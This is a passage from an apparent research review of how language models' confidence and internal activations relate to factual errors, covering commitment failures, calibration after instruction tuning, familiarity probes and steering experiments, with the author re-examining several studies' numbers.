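Yeom and colleagues tested each model on 3,000 short factual questions. They call a wrong answer a commitment failure if the correct answer had a concept mass of at least 0.2 when the model began to answer. In some failures, the first token was wrong, as in the Saint Basil's example. In the rest, the first token fitted the correct answer but the model then wrote something else ("later divergence" in the table).

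| Instruct model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | Wrong first token | Later divergence | Share of wrong answers | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2,751 | 453 | 81 | 372 | 16% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2,671 | 466 | 97 | 369 | 17% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2,262 | 589 | 128 | 461 | 26% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2,117 | 667 | 128 | 539 | 32% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,908 | 777 | 114 | 663 | 41% | 26% |
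| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,559 | 401 | 84 | 317 | 16% | 13% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,054 | 577 | 157 | 420 | 28% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,018 | 657 | 178 | 479 | 33% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,659 | 780 | 170 | 610 | 47% | 26% |

These failures make up a steeply rising share of wrong answers as models get larger, partly because larger models give fewer wrong answers. As a share of all questions, they rise more slowly, by about 70% in Qwen and nearly 100% in Llama. The number of failures with a wrong first token levels off and falls slightly in the largest models, so all of the growth from 9 to 72 billion parameters in Qwen, and from 8 to 70 billion in Llama, comes from answers that diverge after the first token.

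The largest Qwen model also comes from an older generation than the other four, so the step from 9 to 72 billion parameters changes training as well as size. The rise within Qwen3.5 and the similar rise in Llama make this less of a concern.

Instruction tuning isn't needed for the rise. In the Llama base models, commitment failures grew from 18% of wrong answers at 1 billion parameters to 40% at 70 billion. The Qwen 72B base model had a rate of 42%, about the same as its instruct version. (The rates were far lower in most of the small Qwen base models, but those tend to begin with a line break, which leaves little probability for the answer.)

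Comparisons between base and instruct versions also depend on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.1 instead of 0.2, both of the largest base models had higher failure rates than their instruct versions. With 0.4, both had lower failure rates, and the gap was large for Llama (20% for the base model and 37% for the instruct version).

### Do larger models waste more of what they know?

Larger models are wrong less often when they give the correct answer a concept mass of at least 0.2. In the Qwen instruct models, the error rate in these cases falls from 69% at 0.8 billion parameters to 43% at 72 billion. In Llama, it falls from 50% at 1 billion to 38% at 70 billion. Yeom and colleagues don't report these rates, but we can calculate them from their counts of right and wrong answers. By this measure, larger models make better use of their knowledge, whereas Yeom and colleagues write that larger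 models "misfire more often on what they know".

Even a model that made the best possible use of its information would have commitment failures. Suppose that on each of 100 questions, a model gives accurate probabilities of 0.6 to its top answer, 0.3 to a second answer, and 0.1 to many others combined. The model will get about 60 questions right. On about 30, the second answer will be correct, and each of these counts as a commitment failure. On the remaining 10 or so, the correct answer had almost no probability. Commitment failures would then make up about 75% of the errors, although the model could not have chosen better.

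A weaker model that spread its probability over dozens of candidates would have almost no commitment failures, because no candidate would reach 0.2. So we should expect the commitment failure rate to rise as models get better at narrowing down the possible answers, even if they get no worse at using what they know.

### Sharper wrong answers after tuning

Base and instruct models differ most clearly in how much probability they assign to a wrong first token. Yeom and colleagues averaged this probability across failures where the first token was wrong.

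| Family and version | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen instruct | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Qwen base | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Llama instruct | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Llama base | 0.26 | 0.33 |

The values rise with each increase in size in both instruct series. Within Qwen3.5 alone they rise from 0.31 to 0.44, so the trend doesn't depend on the older 72B model. The evidence for the Qwen base models is thin, because the three between 0.8 and 72 billion parameters had only 9 to 34 such failures each. But both large base models had over 100 each, and their wrong tokens were clearly less probable than those of their instruct versions.

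This sharpening doesn't by itself produce more errors. A simple way to sharpen probabilities is to square each one and rescale the results to add up to 1. In the Saint Basil's example, this raises "Mos" from 0.31 to about 0.52 and "Saint" from 0.24 to about 0.32, if the remaining probability is spread thinly over many tokens. The model becomes much more confident in its mistake, but it would have made the same mistake without the sharpening.

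This kind of sharpening never changes which token is most probable, so under greedy decoding it can't turn a right first token into a wrong one. Real tuning also changes the ranking of some tokens, and here it improved accuracy overall, from 37.5% to 44.7% in Llama 70B and from 34.3% to 36.4% in Qwen 72B. The evidence therefore supports the claim that tuned models are more confident when they're wrong, but not that tuning makes them wrong more often.

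### Two ways for the right answer to lose

Two ratios help explain why the first token goes wrong. One is the share of concept mass held by the most probable correct token, and the other compares the wrong token with the whole concept mass:

concentration = P(best correct token) / concept mass

dominance = P(wrong token) / concept mass

For Saint Basil's, the concentration is 0.244 / 0.501 = 0.49 and the dominance is 0.312 / 0.501 = 0.62. The wrong token ranks first only because the correct answer's probability is split across tokens. If the dominance is above 1, the wrong token is more probable than all the correct tokens together, so combining them wouldn't put the correct answer first.

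In Llama 70B, median concentration rose from 0.81 in the base model to 0.99 in the instruct version, so tuning left almost all of the correct answer's probability on a single token. Median dominance rose from 1.13 to 1.45. In Qwen 72B, median concentration rose from 0.76 to 1.00 and median dominance from 1.11 to 1.65. So in large instruct models, a wrong token is usually stronger than the correct answer.

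The Saint Basil's example is unusual even for small instruct models. Median dominance was above 1 in all nine of them, so the wrong token outweighed the whole concept mass in more than half of each model's failures of this kind. The Llama base models, with medians between 0.99 and 1.13, come closest to the pattern in the example.

An attempt to fix the failures supports the same conclusion. Yeom and colleagues grouped similar tokens among the 50 most probable ones and had the model choose the group with the highest total probability. This corrected 5.7% of the wrong-first-token failures in the Llama 70B base model and 6.7% in the Qwen 72B base model, but only 2.4% and 1.8% in the instruct versions, or about four and two questions out of 3,000. A grouping method that recognised "Saint" and "St" as the same word might do better, particularly in base models.

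The paper nevertheless presents split probability as the main difference between these failures and correct answers. In Qwen3.5-9B Instruct, however, most of the gap in the best correct token's probability reflects a gap in total support for the right answer. That token's probability averaged 0.26 in the failures and 0.78 in correct answers, while concept mass averaged about 0.26 and 0.79, according to an appendix. The main text attributes the gap to how the probability is spread, given equal concept mass, but both groups only had to reach a concept mass of 0.2. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.26 and a wrong one 0.44 is probably just unsure.

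### When only the first token is right

Between 73% and 85% of the commitment failures in each instruct model are later divergences. These are poor evidence that the model had encoded the correct answer, because many answers share a first token. If the answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Lambert", the probability of "Adam" counts towards Adam Smith even if the model was going to write "Lambert" from the start. Dates can cause the same problem if the tokeniser splits years into digits. The first token of 1945 is then "1", which will have a probability close to 100% whenever the model is predicting a year between 1000 and 1999.

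The results for Qwen3.5-9B Instruct suggest that such cases are common. The concept mass was at least 0.8 on 840 questions, and the model still got 262 of them (31%) wrong. The first token can hardly have been the problem, because no wrong token could have a probability above 0.2. These 262 errors make up 39% of this model's commitment failures, so raising the cut-off to exclude weak support for the right answer would still leave many of the least informative cases.

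Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that concept mass can't distinguish belief in an answer from commitment to a phrase that starts the same way. They also found that the first two tokens matched the start of an accepted answer in 44% of later divergences in the smallest Qwen instruct model and 77% in the largest. The corresponding figures for Llama were 59% and 83%.

The paper's examples raise a problem with its marking, so a longer match may not be better evidence of knowledge. The examples include "George Washington Carver" for George Washington and "New York Times" for New York. The researchers say they marked a response as right if it contained an accepted answer anywhere. Both responses contain one, so neither could be a failure under that rule.

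Real errors may look like "University of Cambridge" when the correct answer is the University of Oxford. Other responses marked wrong may be right answers in a form missing from the list of accepted answers, such as "Franklin Roosevelt" when only "Franklin D. Roosevelt" is listed. In the two largest instruct models, once the first token was written, the second was almost certain whenever the pair matched an accepted answer. This fits both a confident mistake and a correct answer that the marking missed. Checking a hundred of these responses by hand would show how many are real errors.

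### Is the error visible in the output?

On multiple-choice questions, Yeom and colleagues found that output probabilities separated right from wrong answers much better in instruct models than in base models. The probability of the correct option had an AUROC of 0.974 to 0.999 in the instruct models and 0.558 to 0.748 in the base models, an average gap of 0.29. They compare this with the hidden-state gap of 0.08 and conclude that tuning mainly affects how the model turns hidden states into output. However, their own results for the last layer don't support the 0.08 figure.

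But computing the score requires knowing which option is correct. A model normally picks its most probable option, so it is right when the correct option has the highest probability. If a model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, the score will be close to 1 for right answers and close to 0 for wrong ones, whether or not the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A base model that spreads its probability over line breaks and other words will get a lower AUROC even if it has the same knowledge. The gap of 0.29 therefore mostly measures how strongly models concentrate their probability on one letter.

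Output confidence can be measured without knowing the correct answer, and it gives the opposite result. The table compares its AUROC on the short factual questions for the five pairs in which the base and instruct models had similar accuracy.

| Model | Base | Instruct | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.755 | 0.735 | −0.020 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.781 | 0.776 | −0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.812 | 0.740 | −0.072 |
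| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.745 | 0.719 | −0.026 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.776 | 0.705 | −0.071 |

Output confidence was a worse guide to errors in all five instruct versions. With 3,000 questions, the two largest drops are too big to be noise, although the two smallest could be. In the four Qwen3.5 pairs, the instruct versions did much better, but the filler described earlier makes the base versions' scores unreliable.

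AUROC depends only on how answers rank by confidence, so sharpening that preserved the ranking wouldn't explain the drop. Tuning must also have raised confidence in some wrong answers more than in some right ones, or changed which answers were wrong.

### Calibration before and after post-training

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested calibration in Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 responses to each question and used a second language model to group those with the same meaning. They took the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence, and checked whether that group's answer was right.

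This approach avoids two problems with concept mass. It groups whole answers, so Adam Smith and Adam Lambert count as different, and it measures confidence in the model's own answer without using the correct one. The term "well calibrated", which Yeom and colleagues also apply to concept mass, doesn't fit a score of this kind. If the correct answer is a single token with a probability of 0.6, greedy decoding will always choose it, so the model should be right in all such cases rather than 60% of them.

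Nakkiran and colleagues found that nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. This held for trivia and mathematics, for single-word and full-sentence answers, and even for models with a billion parameters or fewer. Many instruct models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence.

Their explanation starts from the loss that base models learn to minimise. Suppose a model gives its favourite answer a probability c, and that answer is right a fraction a of the time. In a simplified case with only two possible answers, the average loss is

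L(c) = −a log c − (1 − a) log(1 − c)

The expected log loss is lowest when the model's confidence, c, equals its accuracy, a. If a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time, lowering its confidence to 60% reduces the loss from about 0.696 to 0.673. Training should produce such an easy improvement if the model can predict from the question how likely it is to give each answer.

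Training that rewards correct answers has a different optimum. If each right answer earns 1 point, the average reward is

R(c) = a × c + (1 − a) × (1 − c)

With a = 0.6, this equals 0.4 + 0.2c, so the reward is highest when the model gives its most probable answer every time. Developers usually limit how far this training can move a model from its starting point, but the reward still pushes the model towards overconfidence.

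Nakkiran and colleagues compared three stages of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model: the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version further trained with direct preference optimisation. The preference-optimised version was significantly miscalibrated, more so than the other two. This suggests that learning from preferences, more than imitating example responses, makes models overconfident, though the comparison covers only one model lineage. Yeom and colleagues tested no intermediate stages, so the sharpening they attribute to instruction tuning could also come from later post-training.

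The two studies differ on the effect of size. In one study, wrong first tokens became more probable in larger instruct models, but Nakkiran and colleagues found little relation between accuracy, which they used as a stand-in for scale, and calibration error in overconfident models. Both results can be right, because a larger model can be more confident when it's wrong and also be right more often, which leaves the average gap between confidence and accuracy about the same.

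### Confident mistakes on questions a model can answer

How a model answers a question on other occasions is better evidence that it knows the answer than the probability of one token. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly. They then asked the same questions after a short introduction, either a child asking for help with a school project or a story about two students taking a test. When the model answered wrongly, they measured its certainty, for instance by the probability of the first token.

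Between 10% and 40% of these mistakes were confident, meaning that the model's certainty exceeded the threshold that best separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Some confident mistakes also recurred across the two introductions. For Llama on TriviaQA, the two sets of confident mistakes overlapped by 27%, compared with 4% for random sets of mistakes of the same size.

Models made their mistakes with higher certainty after instruction tuning. With the child's introduction, about 20% of the Mistral base model's mistakes had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruct version's mistakes had a probability of at least 0.9. Simhi and colleagues found similar results in Llama and Gemma. The certainty of Gemma-2-27B's mistakes was about the same as that of Gemma-2-9B's, or slightly higher.

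This supports the finding that tuned models make sharper errors, using another method and more model families. But the figures for mistakes don't show that certainty became less useful for detecting them, because tuning may have raised the certainty of right answers too. The story about the students may also lead the model to make mistakes on purpose. Bob, who answers the questions, is the less clever of the two and needs only two right answers out of four to pass, so the model may answer wrongly to fit his character. The child's introduction gives the model no such reason to answer wrongly, which makes its results more convincing.

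### Facts that models store but don't recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. They counted it as known if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of them asked in reverse. For example, one question might ask where Oasis played their first gig, and a reverse question might ask which band played its first gig at that venue.

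GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% without extra reasoning. Reasoning before the answer recovered 40–65% of the facts that models stored but couldn't recall directly. These are closed models, and the study measures only their answers, so it gives no evidence about their hidden states.

Part of the gap comes from the definitions. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. Suppose a model has an independent 90% chance of passing each test. Then 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts would count as stored but only 0.9⁴ = 66% as known, even though recall was no harder than storage. In practice, results on different tests of the same fact are probably correlated, which would make this effect smaller.

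Other results suggest that recall is a separate problem. Models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer, but not when they only had to recognise it among several options. Calderon and colleagues also found that larger models store more facts without necessarily recalling a greater share of them. As models make fewer errors from missing facts, recall failures should make up a larger share of the errors that remain, which could help explain the rising share of commitment failures. The study doesn't compare base models with their instruct versions, so it can't show whether tuning improves or worsens recall.

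### What makes tuned models more confident

One possible cause of the sharpening is a small set of entropy neurons in the last layer. These neurons have large weights but hardly favour any token over another. They act through the final normalisation step, where they can scale all the token scores up or down together. Scaling the scores up widens the gaps between them, which makes the probabilities sharper without changing which token comes first.

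Du and colleagues looked for these neurons in base and tuned versions of three models. For a neuron with output weights w, they calculated how unevenly it affects the vocabulary:

LogitVar(w) = Var[W_U w / (|W_U| × |w|)]

W_U is the same token-scoring matrix as in the logit lens, and |W_U| is the length of each row. A low value means the neuron changes all token scores by similar amounts. The selected neurons are the ten with the lowest values among the quarter of neurons with the largest weights.

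The base and tuned versions had nearly the same entropy neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, the base model shared eight of its ten entropy neurons with the instruct version and all ten with the SFT version. In Mistral-7B, it shared nine with the instruct version and eight with the SFT version. The base and instruct versions of Llama-2-7B shared nine. The weights of the shared neurons were also very similar. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons can't explain why tuned models differ in confidence.

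Their test rules out less than this. It compares only the neurons' weights, but a neuron's effect also depends on how active it is, and changes in earlier layers could make the same neuron much more active after tuning. The researchers also didn't switch off any neurons to see whether the models' confidence changed. Copying the neurons' activity from an instruct model into its base version would be a more direct test. If the base model's probabilities then became sharper, these neurons would be at least part of the explanation.

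## What the signal tracks, and whether it drives the answer

A probe could predict a model's errors without detecting anything about truth. Models tend to be right about familiar subjects and wrong about obscure ones, so a probe that detected only whether the model was recalling stored information would still beat chance. But it would miss errors on familiar subjects when the model strongly recalls the wrong information. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that internal signals mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored information. If so, the signal may also be of limited use for correcting answers, because detecting that recall has failed doesn't supply the missing fact. Researchers who have tried to change answers by changing the activations report conflicting results.

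### Errors that look like correct recall

Cheang and colleagues had two base models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, complete 12,293 sentences about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth, such as "The name of the father of [person] is". They then ran each model again while blocking attention to the person's name. To measure how much this changed the next-token probabilities, from P to Q, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

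JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(v) log [P(v) / M(v)] + ½ Σ Q(v) log [Q(v) / M(v)]

M is the average of P and Q, and the sums cover every token v. The divergence is 0 if blocking the name changes nothing, and reaches its maximum, log 2, if the two runs have no possible token in common.

The cut-off was the average divergence for correct answers. Wrong answers above it are "associated" hallucinations, which depend heavily on what the model has stored about the person. For example, a model might give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because the two names often appear together. Wrong answers below the cut-off are "unassociated", as when a model has little stored about a person and makes up a birthplace. In Llama, 1,406 of the 8,787 wrong answers (16%) were associated, compared with 14% in Mistral.

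Inside Llama, associated errors closely resembled correct answers. The same layers and tokens affected the output in both cases, and the vectors for the person's name were about equally long. For unassociated errors, those vectors were up to about 5% shorter in the middle layers. By layer 25 of 32, the last token's vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, but 0.5 among unassociated errors. Cheang and colleagues explain that information about a familiar person makes these vectors differ from one another, and that without it they mostly reflect the wording the prompts share.

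Next they tested how well several detectors could separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives AUROCs.

| Detector | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Output probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

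Part of this gap follows from how the researchers sorted the errors. Blocking the name can shift a lot of probability when the model is nearly certain of one answer, which gives a high divergence, but there is usually less to shift when the probability is already spread over many answers. The cut-off therefore sorts errors partly by confidence, which helps explain why output probability fails on the associated ones. The lengths of the name vectors are better evidence because they don't depend on attention from later tokens.

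Hidden states do seem to contain some information about truth. The last-token probe scores well above chance on Llama's associated errors, with a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.72. It used only the last layer and 2,000 training examples, so a middle layer or more data might give a higher score. The evidence suggests that the signal mainly reflects recall, with a weaker component that separates right answers from wrong ones even when the model uses information about the subject.

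Cheang and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained Llama to refuse. They used 1,000 unassociated errors paired with refusals and 1,000 correct answers left unchanged. The model then refused 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. That was about the same as the 29.5% it refused among questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

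### What this implies for larger models

Associated errors were more common for well-known people. Among the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 5% of Llama's answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. Among those with the most, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Associated errors made up about 1% of all errors in the first group and 29% in the second.

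Larger models know more about more people, so their errors might also shift toward associated ones. This would be the selection effect described earlier, but with associated errors instead of mix-ups. Llama's AUROC is 0.69 for associated errors and 0.93 for the others. At those values, a last-token probe would score about 0.89 overall if 16% of errors were associated, and 0.81 if half were.

The study doesn't test this inference. Its two models are almost the same size, and comparing famous people with obscure ones varies the questions rather than the model. A larger model might also answer correctly where a smaller one makes an associated error, or represent the remaining errors more distinctly. Applying the same procedure to several sizes of one model family would show whether the share of associated errors rises with size and whether their AUROC stays low.

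### Familiar names in four Polish models

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tests familiarity more directly, using famous, obscure and invented names. It studies Bielik, a family of instruct models built for Polish, in versions with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter version was cut down from a larger model, so it is less suited to a comparison by size. Each model received 504 prompts, with 42 names of each type in each of four categories: athletes, cities, writers and musicians. A typical prompt, translated from Polish, was "Who is Robert Lewandowski? Answer in one sentence."

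At position zero, Brzezinka measured how widely activity was spread across the neurons in each layer's MLP. If neuron i has activation a_i, its share of the total is

p_i = a_i² / Σ a_j²

and the two measures of dispersion are

inverse participation ratio = Σ p_i²

entropy = −Σ p_i log p_i

With four neurons, if one has all the activity, the ratio is 1 and the entropy is 0. If all four are equally active, the ratio is 0.25 and the entropy is log 4, about 1.39. Brzezinka capped the largest 1% of activations before calculating either measure, because a few huge values can otherwise dominate the result.

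Neither measure needs training, but the study used the labels to choose the better measure and the best layer. The same search on shuffled labels scored below about 0.71 in 95% of cases. The table shows the results for athletes, the only category in which the study also checked the models' answers.

| Parameters | Dispersion AUROC, famous or invented | Probe AUROC, famous or invented | Dispersion AUROC, famous or obscure | Famous athletes with all five answers correct |
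|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.946 | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 0.984 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 2 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.957 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 10 of 42 |
| 11B | 0.972 | 0.997 | 0.971 | 19 of 42 |

Even the smallest model clearly separated famous names from the rest, scoring close to 1. As Brzezinka acknowledges, this main contrast is therefore too easy to show whether familiarity gets clearer with size. Dispersion separated famous names from obscure ones about as well, and both groups are real, so the models weren't just reacting to odd-looking invented names. It scored only 0.70 to 0.82 when separating obscure athletes from invented ones.

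The rise in correct answers is probably less steep than it looks, because an athlete counts as correct only if all five sampled answers are right. If all athletes were equally difficult and the answers independent, success rates of 54%, 75% and 85% per answer would produce about 2, 10 and 19 out of 42. When only three of the five answers had to be acceptable, the four models scored 19, 36, 34 and 41. Reliability improved with size under both marking schemes, but not at every step.

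### Familiarity and reliability

A better test of whether familiarity predicts reliability is to compare famous athletes the model was right about with those it was wrong about. The signal was much weaker in this test. In the eight comparisons with at least eight athletes in each group, the better dispersion measure scored between 0.68 and 0.78, which is close to what the best of many layers could reach by chance with so few athletes. The trained probes scored between 0.58 and 0.93, with no consistent change by model size. The 0.93 came from the largest model, which was wrong about only nine athletes in that comparison.

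Brzezinka concludes that dispersion detects familiarity but not reliability. The data fit this conclusion, but 42 athletes are too few to rule out a moderate signal for reliability.

The study also reports that semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of repeated answers varies, predicts correctness where dispersion fails, with AUROCs of up to 0.87. But those scores cover all 126 athletes, including the obscure and invented ones, while the dispersion scores cover only the 42 famous ones. A detector could score well on the larger set just by flagging unfamiliar names.

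Average semantic entropy for famous athletes fell from 0.91 in the smallest model to 0.26 in the largest, so larger models gave more consistent answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Some of this drop must come from larger models answering correctly more often. If their wrong answers also became more consistent, detectors that rely on variation between answers would miss more of them.

The models' activations separated familiar from unfamiliar names, but their answers rarely reflected the difference. Across 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of them obscure or invented, a second language model classified two answers as refusals and one as hedged. Both refusals came from the 11-billion-parameter model. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but it didn't prevent them. With the same prompts, Google's Gemma-4-12B refused all five times for 28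 of the 42 obscure athletes, 24 of the invented ones and 7 of the famous ones. The smaller Gemma-4 model didn't refuse all five times for any athlete. Training therefore seems to affect whether a model acts on unfamiliarity, as the earlier evidence on instruction tuning also suggests.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), a follow-up by the same researcher, used a harder test with 1,200 real Polish names across ten levels of popularity and 240 invented ones. Among the real names, the rank correlation between a probe's familiarity score and Polish Wikipedia page views rose from 0.35 in the smallest Bielik model to 0.57 in the largest. In Qwen3, it was 0.08 at 1.7 billion parameters and 0.11 at 14 billion. Increasing model size alone therefore doesn't make familiarity scores track the popularity of Polish names much more closely.

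Training on Polish text seems to matter more. PLLuM-8B, which is Llama-3.1-8B trained further on Polish, had a correlation of 0.36, compared with 0.19 for the original. Brzezinka attributes the gain to the Polish text alone, but the PLLuM models are also instruction-tuned, which may account for part of it.

Familiarity did predict errors when the names varied widely in popularity. A probe trained only to distinguish real names from invented ones predicted Bielik-11B's errors on real names with an AUROC of 0.76. This agrees with Cheang and colleagues' account. A familiarity signal helps to find errors about people barely familiar to the model, but it does little to detect errors about famous people, such as a false championship added to a footballer's career.

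### Steering wrong answers towards right ones

Roy and colleagues tested whether the signal affects the answer by steering all seven of their models, in three steps:

1. They took the layer where the probe worked best, subtracted one group's average activation (right or wrong answers) from the other's in the compressed space, and converted the difference back into a full-length vector v.
2. For each question the model had got wrong, they replaced the activation h at position zero with h + αv. They tried strengths of 1, 2 and 3 standard deviations in both directions.
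3. They let the model generate its answer normally and checked whether it now exactly matched an accepted one.

When Roy and colleagues steered the models, the correction rate was 0% for all 42 combinations of model and steering strength. It was still 0% when they steered at the final layer or sampled tokens at random. They say the probe may detect something that accompanies hallucination without causing it, or the intervention may have been too crude.

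There are good reasons to doubt the intervention. Changing one position affects the first answer token directly, but it can affect later tokens only through their attention to that position and the text already written. The best layer for detecting errors may also be a poor place to correct them. In GPT-2 Small and Pythia-410M, that layer was at or near the input, and in Qwen2.5-7B it came well after the MLPs that Ryu and colleagues found most important for producing the answer. Because the probes were weak, the direction was probably a noisy estimate.

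A more basic problem is that the vector was the same for every question. Suppose, as a simplification, that the later layers pass the vector on unchanged, and ignore normalisation. The token scores become

W_U(h + αv) = W_U h + αW_U v

where W_U is the token-scoring matrix, as in the logit lens. The last term doesn't depend on the question, so steering would favour the same tokens whether the correct answer was "Canberra" or "Titan". Real layers respond to their input, so a vector could in principle strengthen recall in general. But if the model never learned the fact, no direction for correctness can supply it. This probably applies to many of the errors in Pythia-160M, which answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly.

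Exact matching also ignores partial progress. If steering raised the probability of "Canberra" from 0.10 to 0.30 while "Sydney" stayed at 0.40, the model would still answer "Sydney" and the correction rate would remain zero. Measuring the change in the correct answer's probability would detect this effect. The commitment failures from the previous section would be a better target for steering, at least where the right answer was already a strong candidate.

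Even so, a rate of exactly zero is surprising. Every model gave well over 150 wrong answers, and some were probably near misses, so almost any disturbance should turn a few into matches. With random sampling, the models should also answer some questions correctly on a second attempt without any steering, unless the same random seed fixed nearly every choice. Roy and colleagues don't report how often steering changed the output, or what happened with random vectors of the same length. Without these checks, the result could mean either that the direction doesn't affect correctness or that steering barely changed the model's behaviour.

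### Steering that changes behaviour

Earlier work gave more encouraging results. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) shifted the outputs of selected attention heads along truth directions throughout generation, which improved scores on TruthfulQA. But that benchmark counts a reply such as "I have no comment" as truthful, so a model can score higher by becoming more cautious, without recalling more facts.

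FactCheckmate, the detector described earlier, also adjusts the model's hidden states when it predicts a hallucination. Alnuhait and colleagues report that this makes the output more factual. The adjustment is learned, so it could vary with the question, which a single fixed vector can't do.

The clearest effect comes from Brzezinka's follow-up, which steered refusals in Gemma-4-12B. The familiarity direction was the average activation for famous athletes minus the average for obscure and invented ones, at layer 30 of 48. Brzezinka added it at every position during generation:

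h′ = h + α × (|h| / √3840) × d

Here d is the direction scaled to length 1, and 3,840 is the number of values in the activation. At α = 8, the added vector is about 13% as long as the activation. At α = −24, it is about 39% as long and points opposite to d.

Pushing famous athletes towards "unfamiliar" at α = −24 raised refusals from 24% to 100%. Pushing the others towards "familiar" at α = 8 cut refusals from about 73% to zero, and the model made up fluent biographies for people it didn't know or who didn't exist. Random vectors of the same length never caused a refusal, but they are a crude control because they reduced the output to nonsense at the strengths where the familiarity direction had its full effect.

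The study used the same 42 athletes of each type to find the direction and to test it, which may have inflated the effect. However, the direction separated familiar from unfamiliar athletes almost as well when tested on athletes who weren't used to calculate it, which suggests that it isn't specific to the original names. The experiment shows that a direction based on familiarity can control whether Gemma answers, but provides no evidence that it can make the answer correct. Because the steering covered every position, the experiment also doesn't show that Gemma normally uses this signal at position zero to decide whether to refuse.

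### Are larger models' errors harder to suppress?

Yocam and colleagues tried to suppress the signal directly while the model generated its answer. They chose the 50 numbers in the activation with the largest positive probe weights, which are those that most increase the probe's score for hallucination. For each number they set a baseline b_j, the 80th percentile of its values for right answers. Whenever the probe's score c exceeded 0.45, they reduced any value above its baseline:

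h_j′ = h_j − 0.9 × c × max(h_j − b_j, 0)

If a value is 2.0, its baseline 1.2 and the probe's score 0.8, the new value is about 1.42.

They claim that as models grow, hallucinations become easier to detect but harder to suppress. The next table gives the relevant figures. "Suppression" is the percentage drop in the probe's average score for wrong answers, measured either on saved activations or with the change made as the model runs.

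| Model | Probe's AUROC | Share of the activation changed | Suppression, saved activations | Suppression, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.754 | 6.5% | 4.5% | −1.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.888 | 1.6% | 0.9% | 4.5% |
| LLaMA 3-8B | 0.898 | 1.2% | 0.9% | 6.8% |

On saved activations, suppression was weaker in the two larger models. But the researchers changed 50 numbers in every model, which is a much smaller share of the longer activation vectors in larger models. This could explain most of the difference. In the live version, the one intended for use, suppression was stronger in larger models. Yocam and colleagues also calculated selectivity, the drop for wrong answers divided by the change for right ones. For the best version of their method on saved activations, selectivity was 3.48 in OPT-125M, 1.62 in Phi-3-mini and 5.94 in LLaMA 3-8B. These values don't fit a steady decline with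 model size either.

A lower probe score is also weak evidence of fewer hallucinations, because the method directly reduces the numbers that raise the score. On saved activations, the score falls almost by definition. Better answers would be stronger evidence, but the results there are slight. With the live version, accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA went from 24% to 23% in OPT-125M, from 29% to 28% in Phi-3-mini and from 29% to 33% in LLaMA 3-8B. Even if LLaMA corrected four answers and spoiled none, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.125. The researchers dismiss Phi-3-mini's result because its starting accuracy was close to chance, yet they count LLaMA's improvement from the same starting accuracy. No model produced an exact match when writing its own answers, with or without the method.

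They also report that the live method did not reduce the models' general ability. The models' average uncertainty about ordinary text was the same to four significant figures with and without it. The method may be very precise, or it may rarely have altered anything on such text.

### Why the steering results conflict

These experiments differ in their models, layers and scoring, and in the effect the vector was meant to have. Du and colleagues, whose work on truth directions appears earlier, wanted every false statement to receive the label "TRUE". Brzezinka wanted every question about a famous athlete to lead to a refusal. Roy and colleagues needed a different answer to each question.

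| Study | Intended change | Same change for every prompt? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | "FALSE" to "TRUE" | yes | 0.62 to 0.90 of the possible effect in the Llama and Mistral instruct models |
| Brzezinka | answer to refusal | yes | refusals rose from 24% to 100% |
| Yocam and colleagues | wrong option to right option | no | −1 to +4 percentage points |
| Roy and colleagues | wrong answer to right answer | no | 0% corrected |

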